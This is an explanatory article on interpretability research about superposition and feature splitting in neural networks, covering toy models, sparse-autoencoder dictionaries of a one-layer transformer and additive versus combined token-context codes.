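Elhage and colleagues tested merging with six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the members of each pair gradually moved together and merged. When the features were dense, the network's solution was the same as that of PCA. The members probably merge because telling them apart reduces the loss by at most 1/12 per activation, which interference outweighs once different pairs are often active together. Elhage and colleagues conclude that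 PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. The network tends towards PCA when features are correlated and towards superposition when they are sparse, and it mixes the two when features are both.

As features become rarer in this experiment, a pair goes from sharing one direction to having two neighbouring directions, one for each member, which together cover the same inputs. This is the closest analogue of feature splitting inside a model. The change here is in the model's own weights, whereas Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of a model whose weights stayed fixed. A dictionary that is too small can also merge two features that the model stores separately, so a single latent for a pair does not show that the model merged them.

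The analogy is imperfect, though, because the members of a pair are always active together, whereas features for "the" in different kinds of text form an anticorrelated set. The toy network favoured opposite directions for anticorrelated features, but those features had nothing in common, unlike the features for "the", which share a token.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) focuses on properties that items share. Its network receives the name of an item, such as a canary, and has to output the item's properties. The network has two weight matrices and no ReLU, so it can compute only linear functions, but its learning dynamics are highly nonlinear.

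Take a slight variation on one of their examples. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a table of numbers, separates this one into four patterns, each with a strength s:

- what all four items share, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65
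- animals against plants, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73
- canary against salmon, with s = 1
- oak against rose, with s = 1

If training starts from very small weights, a pattern stays close to zero for a while and then rises steeply. Saxe and colleagues show that it approaches full strength after a time of about

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength. Apart from the logarithm, the network therefore needs only 58% as long to separate animals from plants as to separate the canary from the salmon. Until it learns that finer distinction, the canary and the salmon have practically the same hidden vector. Then the vector branches into two. A network with a single weight matrix learns all the patterns at about the same time and shows no such waves.

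Before the network separates the canary from the salmon, it gives both an output of 1/2 for flying: 1/4 from the pattern that all four items share and 1/4 from the pattern for animals. Learning the finer pattern then raises the canary's output to 1 and lowers the salmon's to 0. Saxe and colleagues found that the salmon's output rises and then falls in this way, and they compare this with the false beliefs that children hold for a time. A merged pair of features produces the same averaging, but here more training resolves it.

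They also proved that broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones in a general kind of tree-shaped data, where properties pass down the branches with a small chance of changing on each. But in other hierarchies, a middle level can have the largest singular values and be learned first if its categories are unusually different from each other, such as birds and fish with mostly opposite properties.

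Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend this result to language models in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By the 20th pass through the training data, its predictions separated animals from plants. Finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between the 40th and 200th passes. Their theory of why the classes emerge in this order assumes a squared-error loss, which language models do not normally use, and at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. It therefore explains branching when dimensions are not scarce.

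Something similar happens when a network has fewer dimensions than features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three dimensions on two correlated sets of three features each. It first learned a linear solution like that of PCA and later a better, non-linear one, in distinct stages visible in the loss. The path varied between runs, but many ended with the features arranged as an octahedron. Each axis had a feature from one set at one end and a feature from the other set at the opposite end, so features from the same set were perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues noted that the directions split during training much as in the work of Saxe and colleagues, and thought the same analysis could probably cover their own case.

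### When interference helps

In all the toy experiments so far, the best interference was the least harmful, but Prieto and colleagues showed that interference can also supply part of the correct answer. In the same toy network, feature i contributes ‖w_i‖² f_i to its own readout, and the other active features add interference.

A small example makes the point. Suppose the features are "animal", "bird" and "fish", each either 0 or 1, and every animal in the data is a bird or a fish. The network has two dimensions. Let each direction have a squared length of 2/3. Let "animal" overlap by 1/3 with each of the other two, while "bird" and "fish" overlap by −1/3. This puts "animal" midway between them, at 60 degrees from each. When the input is a bird, the readouts without a ReLU are:

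| Feature | From the feature itself | From interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Bird | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fish | 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 | 0 |

All three values are correct, and by symmetry the same holds for a fish. For the features that are present, interference adds exactly what the shortened directions leave out, and for the absent feature it cancels to zero. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It works here because "animal" is always the sum of "bird" and "fish", so the data vary in only two independent ways. When the number of independent ways does not exceed the network's width, the best linear network reconstructs every feature without error, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because a decoder without a ReLU can recover the features.

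This encoding depends on every animal in the data being either a bird or a fish. For a reptile, the readout would be 2/3 for "animal" and 1/3 each for "bird" and "fish". Real data usually contain many such exceptions, but a ReLU with a negative bias can remove the false positives while the network still benefits from the helpful part of the interference.

This also explains why the correlated pairs of 2022 lost information when they merged. The two features in each pair had independent strengths, so the difference between them carried information that a single direction could not preserve. In the animal example, no information is left over, and the three directions remain distinct.

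Constructive interference also requires smaller weights. The three squared lengths add up to 2, the number of dimensions, whereas three full-length directions would add up to 3. In general, the total is m for the linear solution and roughly the number of stored features for a network that relies on filtering. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, should therefore favour constructive interference. A tight bottleneck, meaning a width much smaller than the number of features, should also favour it because the difference between the two totals is then large.

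The change from a circle to opposite pairs in wider networks fits this argument. Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features related like the months, so that neighbours tended to be active together. The ReLU network arranged them in a circle below six dimensions and in opposite pairs from six to ten. Twelve features in opposite pairs need six dimensions, so the change came as soon as the pairs fitted. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

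### Words in Wikipedia

The main experiment of Prieto and colleagues takes the correlations between features from real text. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after common function words are left out. Each input is a bag of words, a record that ignores word order, covering 20 successive lines or paragraphs. A feature is 1 if its word occurs anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the toy network on about 1.6 million such inputs. They knew every feature, as in the earlier toy experiments, but had not designed the relations between them.

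With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, personal names and sports. The clusters weakened as the width grew to 800 and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight sizes. The researchers judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the directions. Such maps can exaggerate clustering, but three different mapping methods gave consistent results. A second collection of web text also gave similar results.

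The narrow network's science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The network reconstructed many of these words badly, but even words for which it explained less than 30% of the variance lay in sensible clusters. A word's direction can thus reflect its subject even when the network is too narrow to distinguish it from other words on that subject. Broad distinctions appear first as width increases, just as Saxe and colleagues found that they appear first during training.

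"Christmas" lies near "December", so the presence of "December" raises the readout for "Christmas" through interference. If all the months occur, their contributions nearly cancel. When "Christmas" occurs alone, its output is only about 0.2 instead of 1. The output for "Beatles" is almost zero when the word occurs alone, but in real passages the network explains more than half of the word's variance, because related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, raise its output. Interference improved the output in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", but the network can miss the word when it occurs in a passage about something unrelated.

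Many words still need the ReLU to be recovered. In the network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 that only a non-linear decoder could recover, using half of a word's variance explained as the threshold. The 522 were the most frequent words. This count is weaker evidence for constructive interference than the examples are, because any overlap with another word's direction is enough for a word to qualify, and 800 dimensions could hold 522 words with very little overlap. The months are better evidence. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, their directions formed a circle, no two were perpendicular, and a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance.

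Groups of words also separated at different widths. In narrow networks, both the months and the first ten Roman numerals had ordered, overlapping directions. As the width grew, the months became nearly perpendicular while the numerals still overlapped. The months are more frequent, so errors on them add more to the loss. This resembles feature splitting driven by model width. Related features share a few dimensions in a narrow network and get separate ones in a wider network, starting with the more frequent groups.

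### How far this revises the 2022 picture

Elhage and colleagues had found that correlated features overlap positively when they cannot be perpendicular, but they saw this overlap as the least harmful option when a network has too few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can help the network get the right value, so less overlap is not always better. This accounts for the clusters of related features that Bricken and colleagues had seen in a language model, which are hard to explain if training only keeps interference low.

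Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output when the inputs came from longer passages, which contain more related words. A window of 20 lines or paragraphs may therefore make constructive interference look more important than it is at a single token. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, so its target was again a bag of words. They have no complete theory of when constructive interference outweighs filtering.

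A regular shape can also arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, using data in which no two numbers were correlated. Its number vectors still formed circles, because the network computed the sums with sines and cosines. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend considering the training objective and the statistics of the data when interpreting any shape.

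Two features can get similar directions without ever occurring together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They proved that the months form a circle if the frequency of each pair depends only on the time between the two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to many other symmetries. Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carried information about the seasons. Features for "the" in two related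 kinds of text could likewise have similar directions because they occur near similar words, even though no token ever activates both. These results don't establish whether the MLP layer of a language model arranges them this way, since it responds to context and a word embedding does not.

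## A one-layer language model: how units for "the", the letter P and base64 text divide

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer small enough to check how its MLP layer represents "the" in different kinds of text. They compared dictionaries of different sizes and named the effect they saw feature splitting. Later work such as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) credits them with the observation.

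### The 2023 experiment

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers, differing only in their random starting weights, on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and code. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model of this size needs, because they thought long training might produce cleaner representations. They also expected a small model to have fewer features, so that a dictionary of practical size might cover them all.

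The training data for the dictionaries came from running the models on 40 million passages and recording the 512 neuron activations at 250 tokens in each passage. Training never used the same activation vector twice. The smallest dictionary had 512 latents, equal to the number of neurons, and the largest had 131,072. The dictionaries trained to compare sizes all used the same sparsity penalty weight.

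Some latents stop activating during training. At four points early on, the researchers restarted these latents and pointed each one at an activation vector from the data, strongly favouring vectors that the dictionary reconstructed badly. The restarted latents therefore tend to go where the remaining error is largest, whether because the dictionary has missed something or because it covers something too coarsely.

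Some latents never become useful. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, which the researchers studied most closely, 168 latents were never active on 100 million tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties, leaving 3,636. The problem is worse in very wide dictionaries, where most latents are this rare and have no obvious interpretation, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes from the same team. The notes suggest that the sparsity penalty suppresses these latents before they learn a useful direction. The figure of 131,072 is therefore not an estimate of how many features the model has.

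### Base64: letters, digits and encoded text

Base64 represents binary data with 64 characters: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". Each character stands for six bits, so four characters encode three bytes. For example, three spaces become "ICAg".

The 512-latent dictionary has a single base64 latent, which seems to respond to every token of base64 strings. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, the three latents for letters, digits and encoded text together cover roughly the same tokens. The 16,384-latent dictionary has many more base64 latents.

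The latents for letters and digits favour largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much less support to digits. Bricken and colleagues found this by comparing the latents' logit weights, which measure how much a latent's direction raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The difference explains why the two latents are separate, even though any base64 string mixes letters and digits.

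This difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". The character after a single-digit token therefore cannot be another digit. In a random base64 string, it would otherwise be a digit about 16% of the time (10 characters out of 64). A single-digit token thus helps the model predict what follows, even in random data.

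The latent for encoded text was harder to identify. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. The researchers decoded the strings that activated each of the three latents most, and only this latent's strings contained readable text in ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation. A model can use this distinction because encoded text has different character frequencies from encoded images or random data. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, so the first of each four base64 characters must be a capital letter or a lowercase letter from "a" to "f".

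The digit latent is good evidence that the model treats digits in base64 differently, because the dictionary's training never used the logits. But it doesn't show that the model has a separate feature for those digits. A direction for base64 and another for digits could together produce the same prediction, and the sparsity penalty might then favour one latent for the combination.

The three latents have similar directions, which makes them hard to tell apart. The trained encoder partly offsets this, because the patterns it tests for are further apart than the directions the decoder uses to rebuild the activations.

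A comparable group of latents responds to Arabic text. The main latent for Arabic script does not activate on some occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and another Arabic latent activates on exactly those occurrences. This resembles absorption more than a clean split, since there is still a general latent, but with exceptions.

### "The" in technical prose

The 512-latent dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical writing. The one for "the" in mathematical prose also responds to "this" and to adjectives such as "special", which can also come before a noun. Bricken and colleagues therefore suggest viewing it as both detecting "the" and predicting mathematical noun phrases.

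In the 16,384-latent dictionary, they found narrower versions with more specific predictions:

| Dictionary size | Kind of text | Words favoured after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

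Larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which precedes slightly different noun phrases. One dictionary had over a hundred latents for "the", more than the researchers had expected, and they also found many for "a", "of" and full stops. They suspect that a model can make sharper predictions from the combination of token and context than from the sum of their separate effects.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries are narrower still. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". A sequence of others seems to reproduce part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from the licence text of many computer programs. The researchers could see such apparent memorization only in dictionaries with many latents. They were surprised to find it in a model with 512 neurons, and took it as an example of how much a model can store in superposition.

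### The letter P

Small dictionaries also have many latents that respond strongly to one token, apparently wherever it occurs. One such token is "P" at the start of a word, as in "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits it into "P" and "attern". A latent for this token is odd in the MLP layer because the running vector already contains the current token's lookup vector, so the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without the MLP layer.

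Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary being too small. In their view, the model has many features for "P" in different contexts in this layer, rather than one general feature, and the small dictionary cannot distinguish them. Larger dictionaries contain a variety of "P" latents, with different effects on the neurons and on the predicted tokens.

If this is right, the general latent is misleading and splitting corrects it. But the evidence is weaker than for base64. The researchers found the narrower "P" latents by looking through the dictionary, not with the measure they used for technical prose. Single-token latents also appear when the model's weights are random, so some of them may reflect the text more than what the model learned.

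### Matching latents across dictionaries

To trace how latents divide, the researchers linked latents in different dictionaries using the cosine similarity between their activations. This is the dot product of the two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the activations are proportional and 0 when the latents are never active together.

A plain cosine similarity over all tokens would miss many splits. Suppose a broad latent is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one is active at strength 1 on 10 of those. Their similarity is

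10/√(100 × 10) ≈ 0.32

although the narrow latent lies entirely within the broad one. Bricken and colleagues therefore calculated the similarity twice, first using only the tokens that activate one latent and then only those that activate the other, and kept the larger value. In the example, this masked cosine similarity is 1, because both latents have the same activation on the narrow latent's ten tokens.

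They linked two latents if the value was above about 0.4, which kept the diagram readable while still showing much of the splitting. This threshold is lenient. For latents that are either off or active at strength 1, the measure is the square root of the fraction of one latent's tokens that also activate the other, using whichever latent gives the larger fraction. A value of 0.4 therefore requires a shared fraction of only 0.16, so two latents can be linked even when five-sixths of the narrower one's tokens don't activate the broader one.

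In technical prose, latents at one dictionary size both split and merge to form those at the next, so the links do not form a tree, in which every narrow latent would have exactly one parent. This is not surprising for features that combine a token with a context, because small dictionaries often have latents for a token in any text, or for a kind of text whatever the token. A latent for "the" in physics could link to both a latent for "the" and a latent for physics. Describing splitting as one latent dividing into several is therefore a simplification, although some of the extra links may come from the low threshold.

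### Is it the model or the data?

A dictionary could find patterns in the training text that the model carries in its activations but does not use. The main check against this is the latents' effects on the logits, which provide an independent test because the dictionary is trained only on the activations. Bricken and colleagues subtracted individual latents' contributions from the activations. Removing the Arabic latent, for example, made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they instead fixed latents at high values, the model generated text of the expected kind.

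To test whether people could make sense of the latents, one of the researchers scored samples of latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. Latents scored higher if the tokens they predicted fitted the inputs that activated them. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

#### Shuffled weights

As a control, the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which kept the sizes of the individual weights but destroyed what the model had learned. A dictionary trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them.

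The automated scores were less clear. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each latent and tried to predict its activations from that explanation. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Single-token latents are easy to explain, and the shuffled model had more of them. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

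Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar tests on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe the one-layer result of 2023 as a success for automated scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the higher median for shuffled weights. In their own tests, trained and random models often had similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. The latents of random models again tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models, but not in random ones.

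These controls suggest that a latent for "P" in any context is weak evidence of learning, while a latent for "the" in algebra that predicts algebraic nouns is much better evidence. They do not measure how much splitting the text alone would cause. To measure that, researchers would have to fit dictionaries of several sizes to the shuffled model and compare how its latents divide.

#### A second model

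Bricken and colleagues also compared the 4,096-latent dictionary with one of the same size for their second transformer. They matched each latent to the one in the other dictionary with the most similar activations over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The correlation was 0.85 for the base64 latent that prefers letters and 0.91 for the main Arabic latent.

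The dictionaries thus find much the same latents in models that started from different random weights, so the latents are not accidents of one training run. The researchers acknowledge that the method could still be dividing features artificially, in the same way both times. Some latents had no close match, which they think may be because the two dictionaries split the same features differently.

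The logit weights of the two Arabic latents agreed less well, with a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but they also have small effects on thousands of unrelated tokens, and these effects differ between the models. The researchers interpret these small effects as interference, which they would expect from superposition.

#### Loss recovered

Finally, they measured how well the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the MLP activations. If L is the model's normal loss, L_rec its loss with the reconstruction and L_0 its loss with all the MLP activations set to zero, the fraction recovered is

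(L_0 − L_rec)/(L_0 − L)

This was 79% for the dictionary with 4,096 latents and 94.5% for the one with 131,072. The larger dictionary preserves more of what the model uses, but having 32 times as many latents only reduced the missing share from 21% to 5.5%.

These percentages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because a model with its MLP activations set to zero is a poor baseline. In informal experiments, the researchers reached similarly high figures by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents are the right units, since the 512 neurons reproduce the activations perfectly and most of them are hard to interpret.

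### The "true features" conjecture

Similar latents have similar directions. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from three dictionaries on a two-dimensional map, the latents for base64, Arabic and many other kinds of text each formed their own cluster. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features", which dictionary learning would find given a large enough dictionary.

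A small dictionary can cover a cluster of these features with one latent because a single direction approximates them all quite well. Suppose a hundred features never occur together and have unit-length directions, with a dot product of 0.8 between each pair. One latent along their average direction captures about 80% of the squared length of any of them. The reconstruction points in roughly the right direction but loses what distinguishes one feature from another.

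The same arithmetic suggests that a common word like "the" would split so much because dividing it again can reduce the error more than adding a latent for something new and rare. Suppose the hundred features are equally common, always have strength 1 and together cover 4% of all tokens. Replacing the single latent with a hundred removes a squared error of about 0.2 on each of those tokens, or 0.008 per token overall. That is 0.00008 for each of the 99 extra latents. A latent for a new feature of strength 1 would reduce the error by the same amount if the feature occurred once in 12,500 tokens, and many latents in these dictionaries are rarer than that. This calculation leaves out the sparsity penalty.

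#### Similar effects on the output

The researchers' main explanation for why the features lie so close together is that related features have similar effects on the model's output. For example, full stops in different kinds of text all tend to precede a space and a capital letter. Features that lead to nearly the same predictions could then have nearly the same pattern of neuron activity, with small differences for each context.

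In the toy networks of 2022, each feature had its own output, so two features could occur together but could not share an effect. Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on those networks, acknowledge that their earlier picture of roughly evenly spaced directions was missing something crucial. Features that never occurred together in the toy networks tended to point in opposite directions. Base64 tokens rarely contain both letters and digits, yet the latents for base64 letters and base64 digits have similar directions, which shared output effects would explain.

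The explanation is plausible, but similar outputs do not require similar activations. The MLP layer has 512 neurons, while the running vector that receives its output has only 128 dimensions. At least 384 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the output, and two activation patterns could differ along any of them and still produce the same prediction. Because a dictionary has to reconstruct all 512 dimensions, it could also split a latent over differences that never affect the output. In the examples from technical prose, the splits do affect the output, since the narrower latents make different words more likely.

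We would also expect close directions if the dictionary had cut a single feature into pieces. The clusters on the map fit the conjecture, but they would look much the same if the method had created some of the divisions.

#### Whether the splitting would ever end

If the conjecture is right, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems. A small dictionary gives a summary, a larger one adds detail, and at some size the splitting stops. Bricken and colleagues did not reach that size. Their larger dictionaries kept producing more and rarer latents, which suggested to them that they had not found all of the model's features.

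They mention that the number of features might be ill-defined. Some properties may vary continuously and form a manifold (a curve or surface) in the space of activations, with no separate directions to find. A larger dictionary could then always divide the manifold more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies this case.

Peng and colleagues developed a stricter version of the idea that true features exist. They assumed that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features and that the features occur in enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, they proved that no other exact dictionary can be sparser, and that any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. They also proved that a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most common features if its sparsity is suitable.

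This differs from the 2023 conjecture, in which a small dictionary returns blurred versions of groups of features. Here, a small dictionary returns some of the true features themselves, and a larger one adds rarer features. In their tests, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. That is high if splitting is supposed to be the rule, but the other latents could still split. The figure also comes from embedding models, which represent whole texts, so there may be less need for a separate "the" feature in every subject.

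### Replications, and the width of the model

Other researchers have reproduced the general method. In a comment published with the 2023 paper, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the team, reported that many latents were interpretable in another one-layer model. But more than half of the latents activated extremely rarely, and for nearly all of these the encoder tested for almost the same pattern. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of a team that had independently developed a similar method, describes the two projects as a form of replication, although they studied different parts of their models. Neither Nanda's work nor the other team's replicated feature splitting in particular.

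Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues came closer in *Reading The Dictionary*. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in several languages and fitted six dictionaries with 512 to about 16,000 latents. Individual latents fired less often as the dictionaries grew, as splitting would predict. But the number of active latents stayed roughly constant, and the rest were dead or fired too rarely to measure, so the larger dictionaries probably did not split many latents. The result mainly shows that a larger dictionary does not guarantee more detail, and that much depends on how well training keeps its latents active.

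Both models in the original experiment had 512 neurons, a more basic limit that fitting more dictionaries would not remove. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model with 256 neurons would merge "the" in algebra with "the" in physics, or whether their directions would be further apart in a model with 2,048. To test this directly, one could train one-layer language models of several widths on the same text, fit the same range of dictionaries to each, and compare the latents for "the" and the angles between them. No such study seems to have been published.

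The closest related work compares whole models of different sizes, which usually differ in depth as well as width. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using classifiers that detect a given property from only a few neurons. In larger models, some properties, such as facts about people, became easier to detect from a single neuron. Others, such as parts of speech, changed little, and some of the simplest properties of the text were easiest to detect in the smallest models.

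The paper suggests that increasing model size has two opposing effects. Larger models can give single neurons to properties that smaller models represent less well, but they can also replace a general neuron with several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. No single neuron in the larger model would then detect all capitals, so a one-neuron classifier would do worse on it. This "neuron splitting" would be a change in the model itself. The capital-letters example is hypothetical, and the classifier scores are only indirect evidence for neuron splitting.

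*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents. This result is equally consistent with larger models drawing finer distinctions, representing more unrelated features, or having activations that are harder to compress, because reconstruction error does not show whether an added latent divides an old one or represents something new.

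## Why one word would get many directions: adding token and context, or combining them

A dictionary with over a hundred latents for "the" could come from two different models. One has a separate direction for "the" in each kind of text. The other has one direction for "the" and one for each kind of text, and adds the two that apply. A dictionary could have a separate latent for each sum, so we can't tell from the latents alone which model they came from. But the two models differ in what they can predict.

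### Two codes for "the" in algebra

Let t_i be the direction of token i and c_j the direction of context j, meaning a kind of text such as algebra. An additive code represents the token in its context by the sum

h_ij = t_i + c_j

A combined code gives each pair a direction of its own:

h_ij = e_ij

With 50 tokens and 40 contexts, the additive code needs 50 + 40 = 90 directions, while the combined code needs 50 × 40 = 2,000.

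In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) compares such codes using coloured shapes. If every coloured shape has its own neuron, a later neuron can pick out any set of them, such as black circles and white triangles but not white circles or black triangles. With one neuron per colour and one per shape, no weighted sum can pick out that set. The scores of the two wanted shapes add up to the same total as the scores of the two unwanted ones, so the wanted shapes can't both score higher than both unwanted ones.

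The additive code generalizes better. With it, a model can apply what it learns about algebra from one token to the others, while with a combined code it has to learn each pair of token and context separately.

Researchers often test for a property by training a linear classifier, or probe, on a model's activations. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would succeed on the combined code by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes. So a successful probe for "algebra" doesn't show that a model has a separate direction for algebra.

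### When addition fails

Suppose the logit of some next word is a linear function of h. Under the additive code it must have the form a_i + b_j, with one term for the token and one for the context. Now take two tokens and two contexts, write L for the logit of that next word, and calculate the difference of differences:

D = [L(the, algebra) − L(a, algebra)] − [L(the, machine learning) − L(a, machine learning)]

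The context terms cancel within each bracket, so both brackets equal the difference between the two token terms, and D is zero whatever the directions are. If the target logits have a nonzero D, no linear readout of an additive code can fit them. Conversely, if D is zero for every choice of two tokens and two contexts, there are token and context terms that fit the whole table of logits exactly.

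Here is an example with invented logits for "quotient":

| Token and context | Wanted logit | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in algebra | 6 | 5 |
| "a" in algebra | 2 | 3 |
| "the" in machine learning | 0 | 1 |
| "a" in machine learning | 0 | −1 |

The difference of differences is D = (6 − 2) − (0 − 0) = 4. The additive fit has to give "the" the same advantage over "a" in both contexts, and the best compromise is 2. Each logit is then off by 1, which changes the odds of "quotient" by a factor of about 2.7. In algebra, the model would give "quotient" too low a probability after "the" and too high a probability after "a". The largest error of any additive fit is at least |D|/4, because the four errors must themselves have a difference of differences of size |D|.

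The logits in the table are relative to a second word, say "first", whose logit is zero in all four cases. A reference word is necessary because adding the same number to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that number could differ between cases. With an additive code, replacing "a" with "the" must multiply the odds of "quotient" against "first" by the same factor in every context. But the wanted factor is about 55 in algebra and 1 in machine learning.

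For one next word, the 50 tokens and 40 contexts give 2,000 logits. An additive readout has only 89 degrees of freedom (50 token terms plus 40 context terms, minus one because raising all the token terms and lowering all the context terms by the same amount changes no logit). The other 1,911 degrees of freedom are independent differences of differences, which an additive readout sets to zero.

However, a prediction can be specific to a context without requiring a combined code. If the wanted logit for "a" in machine learning were −4 instead of 0, D would be zero and an additive code would fit perfectly, but "quotient" would still be far more likely after "the" in algebra than after "the" in machine learning. So finding that the latents for "the" in these two subjects favour different nouns does not show that a combined code is needed.

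Bricken and colleagues consider both explanations for their latents. The model might add separate token and context directions, which dictionary learning then merges because one active latent per token is sparser than two. Or the model might itself combine token and context to make sharper predictions than a sum allows, which they think is true to some extent. Their argument for this second explanation is right wherever D is large, but it only concerns what the model could gain, and they did not measure how often a sum would be inadequate.

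### How an MLP layer combines a token with its context

The input to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer is roughly the sum of the token's lookup vector and whatever attention has added about the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studied attention heads in the first layer of GPT2-Small whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content. Their combined output is approximately a linear summary of the surrounding text. Gibson used this approximation to find hundreds of neurons in the first MLP layer that respond to context.

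The lookup vector and the attention output also reach the logits directly, so the additive part of a prediction doesn't need the MLP layer. This makes training more likely to use the layer's neurons for combinations. Attention can produce some combinations too, because the current token influences which earlier tokens it draws on. But as Bricken and colleagues note, attention is mostly suited to relations between two inputs and an output, while an MLP layer can respond to a conjunction of many tokens.

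A single neuron is enough for one pair. Let T be 1 if the token is "the" and C be 1 if the text is algebra, and let both be 0 otherwise. The neuron

ReLU(T + C − 1)

outputs 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases, so its own difference of differences is 1. A readout that adds 2 for algebra and 4 times this neuron's output reproduces all four wanted logits in the table.

A layer with 512 neurons can't give each of the 2,000 pairs its own neuron, but pairs can share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction in which each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the activations of the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives the readout for that pair.

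Suppose each of 512 neurons is connected to each of the 90 tokens and contexts with probability 1/4. A token-context pair then activates about 32 neurons. Of these, about 8 also fire for another pair with the same token, and about 2 fire for a pair with a different token and a different context. The readout for "the" in algebra is therefore 1 for its own pair, about 0.25 for "the" in machine learning and about 0.06 for an unrelated pair. A threshold of 0.75 would remove nearly all of this interference.

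In this construction, the patterns for "the" in different contexts overlap more with each other than with unrelated patterns because they share an input. This could partly explain why similar latents have similar directions, in addition to the similar effects on the output that Bricken and colleagues emphasize.

These weights are designed, and the theory doesn't show that training would find them. Shi and colleagues also report that a suitable random layer makes all such pairs readable by a linear map, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Being able to read "the" in algebra from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model learned or uses this combination.

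### Why pairs that never occur together are cheap to store

Only one token can be the current token. If the contexts also exclude each other, exactly one of the 2,000 token-context pairs is active at a time, so the pairs are anticorrelated. Their directions can overlap without two active pairs ever interfering with each other, and a threshold can filter out the active pair's interference with the inactive ones.

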